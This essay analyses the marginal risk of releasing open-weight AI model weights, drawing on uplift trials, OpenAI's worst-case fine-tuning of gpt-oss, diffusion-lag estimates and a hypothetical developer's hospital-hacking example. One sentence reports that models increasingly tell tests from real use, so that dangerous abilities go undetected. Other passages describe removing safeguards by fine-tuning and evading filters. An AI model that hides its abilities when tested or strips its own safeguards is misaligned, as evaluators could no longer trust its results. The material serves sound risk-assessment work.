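Some developers already publish part of this information. Anthropic now commits to regular Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets this as a commitment to be candid even when a model poses a serious absolute risk but adds little to what competitors' models already make possible.

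Developers should choose both baselines before they test the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organization decides during planning how it will judge risk, before it analyzes any results. A developer that chose the baselines afterward could pick whichever comparison looked best, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-2's credibility scores.

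Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reducing the total is the hardest of these because no single developer controls it. Alder can decide not to add a fifth shutdown, but reducing the existing four will require action by hospitals, governments and other developers.

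## Measuring what the system adds to an attacker's ability

Alder's estimate of one extra shutdown a year depends on the break-in rate rising from 4% to 5%, which nobody has measured. Alder could look for evidence by comparing benchmark scores, testing a copy of the model adapted for harm, or running a trial with people. Each method costs more than the one before and more closely resembles a real attack.

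A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. Alder could run its model and the best open-weight model through the same benchmark and quickly learn which is better at finding flaws in software. But no attacker takes part in such a test, so the scores can't show how much a criminal would gain from the better model. Benchmarks are more useful for ruling danger out. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic says it uses most of its tests this way. A low enough score lets the company conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but showing that it has one typically requires trials with people.

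In worst-case testing, the developer retrains a copy of the model, as an attacker might, to be as useful as possible for a particular harm, and then tests the copy. The result is an estimate of the most that anyone could get out of the published weights, although a more skilled or patient attacker might get more. It is usually a test score, so it doesn't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

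In a controlled trial, researchers divide people into groups, preferably at random, let only some of them use the model, and give everyone the same task. This is the only one of the three methods that measures uplift directly. But researchers can't let participants carry out an attack, so the task has to be writing a plan or doing laboratory work that needs similar skills. Few developers had published such a trial by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

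### Testing the weights without the filters

Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get the filters on the developer's servers, as DeepSeek's testing rule reflects. A developer can publish filters along with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that users can trivially disable them. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. An assessor who tests a hosted service with its filters on is therefore testing a different system from the one a criminal would use after downloading the weights.

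Refusal rates have a similar weakness. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or steers away from an average of 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is useful to a business that plans to run Beam unchanged, but it offers little reassurance about a criminal who is willing to retrain the model first.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

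OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates don't measure what a determined attacker might achieve by training the model to be better at causing harm.

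The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods. For biology, they trained a copy of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, handle specialist tasks and make better use of web searches. For cybersecurity, they trained another copy on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions and similar sources, then tested it on professional-level puzzles and five simulated computer networks.

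They compared the biology copy with four other models. One was a version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, that didn't refuse requests. This approximated what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards. The other three were leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They compared the cybersecurity copy only with o3.

| Test | Adapted gpt-oss compared with o3 | Adapted gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
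|---|---|---|
| Unwritten biological know-how | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher than all three, by more than chance would explain |
| Average of four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About the same | Three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528; no result for the other two |
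| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | No comparison |
| Simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | No comparison |

The questions about biological threats show why OpenAI adapted the model. The version it released scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the adapted copy beat the researchers' approximate score of 20% for human experts. If OpenAI had tested only the released version, it would have mistaken its refusals for a lack of ability. But the adapted copy still fell short of the experts' 54% at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that problem.

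The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. A criminal could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but a hospital might well notice them on its live network.

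OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison with o3 mainly concerned absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The adapted copy of gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests. The comparison with open-weight models was more relevant to marginal risk, because o3 was available only behind safeguards.

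The case for a small marginal risk was fairly strong, because the main flaw in the comparison probably exaggerated that risk. OpenAI adapted its own model, gpt-oss, but not the other open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with those. When it compared them with the released version of gpt-oss, without web search, at least one scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. The evidence on absolute risk was weaker, because the researchers had limited training data and gave the model only basic tools. A well-equipped attacker might have got further.

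The comparison models are out of date. By November 2026 Reflection AI was comparing Beam with newer models, including Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A new model no better than gpt-oss would add little to what criminals can already download, but the 2025 results can't justify publishing a model as capable as today's best. At least one of the tests may also be too easy for today's models. Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on the test of unwritten know-how, and that the best models were within five points of the experts. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

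### What happened when people used the models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, including filters that block help with biological and other weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the safeguards as a precaution. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it hadn't established that it was.

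Part of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Opus 4 raised the average score by a factor of 2.53.

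Anthropic had calculated that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but too close to it for the company to be confident. The small groups made the result very uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 percentage points for both averages, and the extremes of those ranges give factors of 1.3 and 6.3. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. The trial was a reasonable basis for caution, but it didn't show that anyone could have carried out a better plan.

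Whether models help with the physical work is a separate question. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped, though even the participants without it did surprisingly well. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the Forum helped to fund. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used a model.

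Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide (0.24 to 2.62). The models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. There were some signs of a benefit. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the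 researchers tracked.

Novices gained much more when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which models made novices about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had a technical background, mostly did one longer task each, either with models or without.

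Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The published factor of 4.16, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87, compares the odds of a correct answer. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts with only the internet. The exception to the general improvement was a long virology task on which models didn't help, perhaps because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper.

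Amazon ran a larger planning trial on a model it had not yet released. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report that 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some used the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which method each person had used.

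Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans people wrote from scratch and in plans they revised. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans improved least. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. This was a sensible check for a hosted service, but a developer planning to publish the weights would have to repeat it without the filter.

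### Why the trials disagree

The trials differed in the work they set, how long people had, and what the models were allowed to do.

| Trial | Time available | Safeguards on the models | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to two days | Removed | Experts' grades for a written plan |
| Hong and colleagues | 39 sessions of four hours | Safety filters off | Completed laboratory tasks |
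| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Left on | Correct answers and completed computer tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | One or two planning stages | Those of a pre-release model | Experts' grades for a written plan |

Novices improved a lot on the computer tasks but little in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The quality of the models probably doesn't explain the difference, because both trials used leading models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards don't explain it either, since only the models used for the computer tasks still had them. In that trial, 90% of participants with models gave no indication that the safeguards had been difficult to get past.

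The laboratory result is also too imprecise to rule out a large benefit, so it doesn't prove that models don't help. The upper end of its range for a typical task is a factor of 2.62, slightly above the factor of 2.53 by which Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of written plans, though the two factors measure different things.

The two planning trials are harder to reconcile, because both included biological weapons. Anthropic found that AI help made the plans much better, while Amazon found no material improvement. The companies tested different models with different graders, and Anthropic's groups were small enough that chance could have exaggerated the effect. Amazon also set a demanding standard for material uplift, so a model could have improved some aspects of the biological plans without meeting it.

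### How a score can mislead

A benchmark score can rise sharply without helping attackers much if something else is holding them back. Suppose that criminals using today's best open-weight model find a usable flaw in 40% of hospital networks, and that one in ten of those flaws gets them in. They would break into 4% of the networks they attack. If Alder's model finds a usable flaw in 50% of networks, break-ins rise to 5%:

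**Today's best open-weight model: 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%**

**Alder's model: 0.50 × 0.10 = 5%**

Even a model that found a flaw in every network would raise break-ins only to 10%, because nine out of ten attempts to use the flaws would still fail. A benchmark that tested only flaw-finding could also understate the added risk. If a model found no additional flaws but doubled the criminals' chance of successfully using each one, break-ins would rise from 4% to 8%, but the benchmark would show no change.

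Biology provides a real example of the gap between test scores and success in practice. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet o3 was among the models available in the laboratory trial, where novices with models did no better at completing the core tasks than novices without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and recognize a bad answer, while novices often can't. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and novices in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

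Even novices who became skilled in the laboratory would face other obstacles, such as obtaining the equipment and materials that the trial supplied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future version of the trial found that models increased success fivefold. Given that result, they forecast only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Their forecast is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it illustrates why an assessor can't simply multiply expected deaths by the uplift from a trial.

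Tests can also underestimate a model because of poor elicitation, meaning that the people using it don't draw out its full ability. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Attackers who learned to use the models better, or trusted them more, might therefore gain more than the trial suggests. Participants in the laboratory trial had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis.

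The choice of participants matters for the same reason. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can judge a model's answers. If so, a trial with novices could miss most of the uplift for someone like the microbiologist in Zhang's attacker profile.

A low score might also reflect how a model behaves when tested rather than what it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Retraining a copy to perform the task, as OpenAI did, probably reduces this problem because the training rewards high scores, but it can't guarantee that the copy performs as well as it can.

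Even an accurate test can become outdated after the weights are public. Someone may connect the model to specialist tools, find a better way to train it or build software that lets it plan longer tasks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate tools could have improved their adapted model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because later systems make fewer errors in biological analysis.

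Improved tools may strengthen the baseline as well. If a new tool made both Alder's model and today's best open-weight model 20% more effective, expected shutdowns would rise from five to six a year with Alder's model and from four to 4.8 without it. The marginal risk would grow from one shutdown a year to 1.2. But if the tool worked only with Alder's model, the marginal risk would double to two. Alder should therefore test its model with the best tools available, and its estimate should allow for later improvements to those tools.

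### Designing Alder's trial

Alder could try to measure the break-in rate directly by asking people to attack realistic practice networks. But the difference between 4% and 5% is so small that Alder would need about 6,700 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring only whether people find a usable flaw would be much easier, because detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 attempts in each group. Alder could then multiply the result by the chance of getting in through a flaw, as long as it checked separately that its model didn't change that chance.

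Alder would also have to decide what the comparison group could use. All four biology trials compared people who had models with people who had only the internet, so they measured uplift over a world without modern AI. That baseline would exaggerate the effect of publishing Alder's model, which makes a break-in 2.5 times as likely as without modern AI, but only 1.25 times as likely as with today's best open-weight model.

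Reflection AI made the more relevant comparison in a 20-person planning trial, which tested Beam against Kimi K3, an open-weight model that attackers could already use. It found no statistically significant difference, but a trial that small could detect only a large effect, so the result is weak evidence that Beam adds nothing. If Alder gave its comparison group the best open-weight model and recruited enough people, it would at least measure the difference its own decision could make.

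## Estimating how soon others would have the same capability

Even a perfect trial would tell Alder only how much harm its model adds per year while criminals have nothing else as good. As in the case of the competitor that publishes on July 1, Alder's release adds harm mainly until the date when an equal model would have arrived anyway:

**total added harm = added harm per year × diffusion lag in years**

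The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in one model and its arrival in models that many others can use. Alder's model adds one shutdown a year, so publishing it adds 0.5 shutdowns in total if the lag is six months and 1.0 if it is twelve. If people can already download an equally capable model, the lag is zero and so is the added harm. Reflection AI judged Beam to be roughly in this position for biological weapons, calling its contribution "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

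Part of the lag may have passed by the time the developer decides whether to release. Suppose a competitor began selling hosted access to an equally good model four months ago, and open-weight models usually take six months to match a hosted one. Alder would then bring the capability forward by only about two months, which adds 0.17 shutdowns.

Competitors may also catch up in stages. If another developer published a model three months after Alder's release that raised shutdowns to 4.5 a year, and a model equal to Alder's followed at six months, Alder's release would add harm at the full rate for the first three months and at half that rate for the next three. It would add 0.375 shutdowns in total instead of 0.5.

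Alder doesn't know the lag, so it should use the average of the possible lags, which can be much longer than the likeliest one. If there is an 80% chance that an equal model arrives in six months and a 20% chance that it takes three years, the average is a full year:

**0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0**

Using only the most likely lag would halve the estimate. Alder's assessment would also have to cover all three years, because stopping after the first year would miss most of the harm in the slow case.

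### How a capability spreads

The slowest route is usually independent development, in which a competitor trains its own model with its own data and computers. This tends to get cheaper as chips improve and developers learn to train more efficiently. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained the May 2025 version of its R1 model with about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. R1 still scored 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

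Competitors can save more time by using published methods. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of closed models frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that open research often draws on improvements in closed systems. Published weights save even more time because a developer can continue training an existing model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced the stronger GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026), a web article that quotes the announcement, reports that both use the same base model and that every improvement came from further training. An outsider might have needed longer than two months, since Z.ai knew the base model best.

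Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A competitor sends a strong model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Competitors can do this through hosted access, though the host can close suspicious accounts. With published weights, they can generate as many answers as their computing budget allows.

A group that steals a model's weights gains its capability without having to develop it. If someone leaks the weights online, everyone with suitable hardware gains it too. Attackers may also buy access to a hosted model through an intermediary, without needing the weights.

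These routes operate at the same time, so an assessor who considered only one would overestimate the expected lag. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models each route as having a constant chance of success at every moment and adds the rates. In this model, if two independent routes would each take a year on average, the first to succeed would take six months on average. But real routes aren't fully independent. A chip shortage could slow several of them at once, and Commey's model excludes such common shocks.

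The lag also depends on who the attackers are. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable capability. In Commey's baseline case, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, so there is a 39% chance that they still have none after a year. Opportunistic attackers with almost no other route would still have none, so a release would give them nearly its full benefit. The 1.05 years is assumed, not measured, but the difference between the two groups could change Alder's answer.

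Suppose organized gangs would cause 0.6 of the extra shutdown each year and less capable gangs would cause 0.4. If the organized gangs could find a substitute within three months while the others had to wait a year for a free download, publishing would add 0.55 shutdowns:

**0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55**

The less capable gangs would cause nearly three quarters of that total, even though they cause fewer of the extra shutdowns per year.

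### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that scored as well, and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way depends on the date of measurement, because it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

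Four other major open-weight releases since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla favors open-source AI, but its result is close to Epoch's.

For Alder, the lag in hacking ability is more relevant than the general lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

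The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or working out how an unfamiliar program functions. It also had them attack simulated networks without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. A model may also get stuck on a network because it plans badly over long periods, not because it lacks hacking skill.

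The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also estimated a four-month lag in GLM-5.2's cyber ability. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators used a statistical method developed for human exams, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. CAISI then looked for the earlier model with the most similar estimated ability. By this method, GLM-5.2 was six months behind in overall ability.

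Two newer results suggest that the cyber lag persists but has not grown much. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Counting back from Z.ai's announcement in August, rather than from October as they did, gives about four to five months, which is consistent with AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.

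In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, shows an open-weight model matching a closed model from June on three new, better-defended networks. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held".

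| Source and date | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
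| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months, counted from October |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

A shorter lag reduces the harm attributable to one release without making anyone safer. Publishing Alder's model would add 0.5 to 0.83 shutdowns with AISI's lags for 2025, but 0.33 to 0.58 with the shorter lags from July 2026. With the shorter lags, hospitals would also have less time to prepare before criminals could download a model with the capabilities of the best hosted models.

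### What an average lag hides

When its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on Raschka's general index but about five months behind on AISI's simulated networks. Differences between the tests could explain part of this gap. Moonshot may also have limited the model's hacking ability on purpose. The company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If competitors deliberately limit a dangerous ability, a lag measured on a general index will make Alder's release look less harmful than it is.

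There is much less evidence about the lag in biology. The adapted gpt-oss and other open-weight models were close to OpenAI's o3 on some biology tests in 2025, but similar scores don't show how many months behind they were. SecureBio has since launched a biology index built with the same method as Epoch's, which could be used to estimate the lag. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions a lag of about four months, but this appears to be the general figure rather than a result from biology tests. The lag may also grow. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary systems.

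Safeguards also complicate the comparison. SecureBio tested 52 models and found that the most cautious refused almost all dangerous biological questions, but no open-weight model refused even half. For people who can't get past safeguards, a capability may therefore become available only when an open-weight model has it.

Public benchmarks can make followers look closer than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, or concentrate on the skills that well-known tests measure. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private data. For Alder, using the lags from the private benchmarks instead of the public ones would raise the estimate from 0.33–0.5 shutdowns to 0.67–0.83.

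CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same problem in a single model. Z.ai described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. On a public set of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. Both scores are close to the maximum, so that test could hardly show any gap in ability between the two models.

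An average score can also hide a missing ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with other models on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. If criminals need that last step to get into a hospital's systems, a model that has caught up only on the earlier steps can't yet substitute for the strongest models.

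Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The attack path was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. Even so, a gang that can try repeatedly may care more about the one success than about the average.

Some errors make open-weight models look too weak. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it didn't optimize its setup for each one. Raschka points out that lags measured from a closed model's public release leave out the time its developer had it in private. If Alder is deciding about a model it has just finished training, it should measure the lag from now rather than from the day it expects to launch a hosted service.

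Criminals also need hardware and skill before they can use a published model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Storing them at one byte each would take 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2 on rented data-center chips, and renting makes hardware less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they trailed. Criminals would still need the skill to connect a model to hacking tools and direct it at a target.

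Such delays affect Alder's calculation only if they differ between the two futures. Suppose criminals need two months to set up any large model. If Alder publishes on January 1 and a competitor would publish on July 1, criminals could start using the capability on March 1 instead of September 1, still six months earlier. But if the competitor's model were small enough to use at once, the difference would be four months and the added harm would fall to 0.33 shutdowns.

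### How a release changes the lag

The formula uses the time others would take to match Alder's model if Alder held it back. Measured lags come from a period when leading developers were releasing their models, at least as hosted services, so competitors could train on the models' answers and see what was possible. If the leaders had kept their work secret, the followers would probably have taken longer. Measured lags are therefore a reasonable guide if Alder would otherwise offer hosted access, but probably too short if it would otherwise release nothing.

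Publishing a model's weights helps competitors more than hosting the model does, both with further training and with distillation. Even a competitor that never downloads the model learns that the capability is achievable, which makes it easier to justify spending money to match it. An announcement alone might have this effect. Nobody knows how many of the groups that replicated GPT-2 would have tried if OpenAI had said nothing.

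Suppose Alder sees that open-weight models usually trail by six months and puts that figure into the formula, getting 0.5 added shutdowns. But suppose that without access to Alder's work, competitors would need nine months to publish an equal model and 18 months to publish a stronger one that raised shutdowns from five a year to six. Building on Alder's weights would cut the 18 months to 15.

| | Alder ignores its influence on competitors | Alder includes it |
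|---|---|---|
| Equal model arrives if Alder releases nothing | After 6 months | After 9 months |
| Stronger model arrives if Alder releases nothing | After 18 months | After 18 months |
| Stronger model arrives if Alder publishes | After 18 months | After 15 months |
| Shutdowns added before an equal model would have arrived | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Shutdowns added because the stronger model arrives sooner | 0 | 0.25 |
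| Total added shutdowns | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If Alder ignored its own influence, it would report half the true effect. A one-year assessment would reveal only part of this error, because the stronger model arrives in the second year.

The same error is easy to make in hindsight. In the example, a competitor would have needed nine months to publish an equal model without Alder's weights. If it used them and published three months after Alder did, Alder might wrongly conclude that its release had made only three months' difference and added 0.25 shutdowns, even though the competitor was that quick partly because of the release.

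Withholding a valuable capability, on the other hand, gives others a stronger reason to seek it elsewhere. Attackers in Commey's model put more effort into finding a substitute when access is worth more to them. Some competitors might also decide not to build their own model if they can download one for free. Commey compares release policies on the assumption that the policy doesn't affect how quickly people find substitutes, and leaves the case where it does to future work.

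Alder can at least ask forecasters when an equally capable open-weight model would appear if Alder released nothing, and when one would appear if Alder offered only hosted access. It also needs two estimates of when the next, stronger model would appear, one with Alder's weights in circulation and one without. If Alder asks only how far open-weight models usually trail, the answer will already reflect the help they got from earlier releases.

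## Weighing help to defenders against help to attackers

Alder's estimate so far counts only what criminals would do with its model. Hospitals and the companies that write their software could use the same model to find flaws and fix them before criminals exploit them. If Alder leaves this out, it measures misuse rather than the change in total harm.

Alder's model raises the share of attempts that end in a shutdown from 0.4% to 0.5%. If defenders' use of the model then cut that rate by 20%, the release would be neutral:

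**0.5% × (1 − 0.20) = 0.4%**

A bigger cut would make the marginal risk negative. The more a model helps attackers, the more it has to help defenders to compensate. If Alder's model had doubled the success rate, defenders would have to use it to halve that rate to bring the marginal risk back to zero.

Help to defenders also has to be measured against what they could do without the published weights. If hospitals could make the same repairs through hosted access or with a model they already use, Alder can't count those repairs as a benefit of publishing the weights.

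### What decides the balance

Criminals can use a published model as soon as they set it up, but a fix protects a hospital only after somebody has found the flaw, written the fix and installed it. Suppose that fixes have no effect for six months and then cut the success rate of attacks by 20%, whichever tool criminals use. How many attacks succeed that year depends on whether criminals or defenders get the model first.

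| Who can use Alder's model | Shutdowns, January to June | Shutdowns, July to December | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | None |
| Everyone from January 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Vetted defenders from January 1, everyone from July 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | None |
| Vetted defenders only | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

In the third row, defenders get a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers can use it freely. Six months is just long enough here for the repairs to take effect before criminals get the model.

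The size of the cut depends on how many flaws defenders repair. With Alder's model, criminals find a usable flaw in half of hospital networks, and defenders have to bring that down to 40% for the release to be neutral. If all flaws are equally easy to find and criminals find each one independently, then:

**chance of finding a usable flaw = 1 − 0.5^(share of flaws still unrepaired)**

Hospitals would need to repair about 26% of the flaws to cut the success rate by a fifth, to 40%. They need to repair more than a fifth because a criminal who misses one flaw may find another. In practice, the flaws that defenders find first are probably also the easiest for criminals to find, so early repairs may help more than this formula implies.

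Releasing a software fix can temporarily increase the risk to anyone who hasn't installed it. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, which makes hospitals that haven't installed the fix easier targets. AI makes these attacks cheaper. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* that Anthropic spent $20.40 to have one model write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for a vulnerability that was already public. Some flaws are never fixed. If a hospital scanner runs software that its maker no longer updates, the hospital can only disconnect the scanner from the network or accept the risk.

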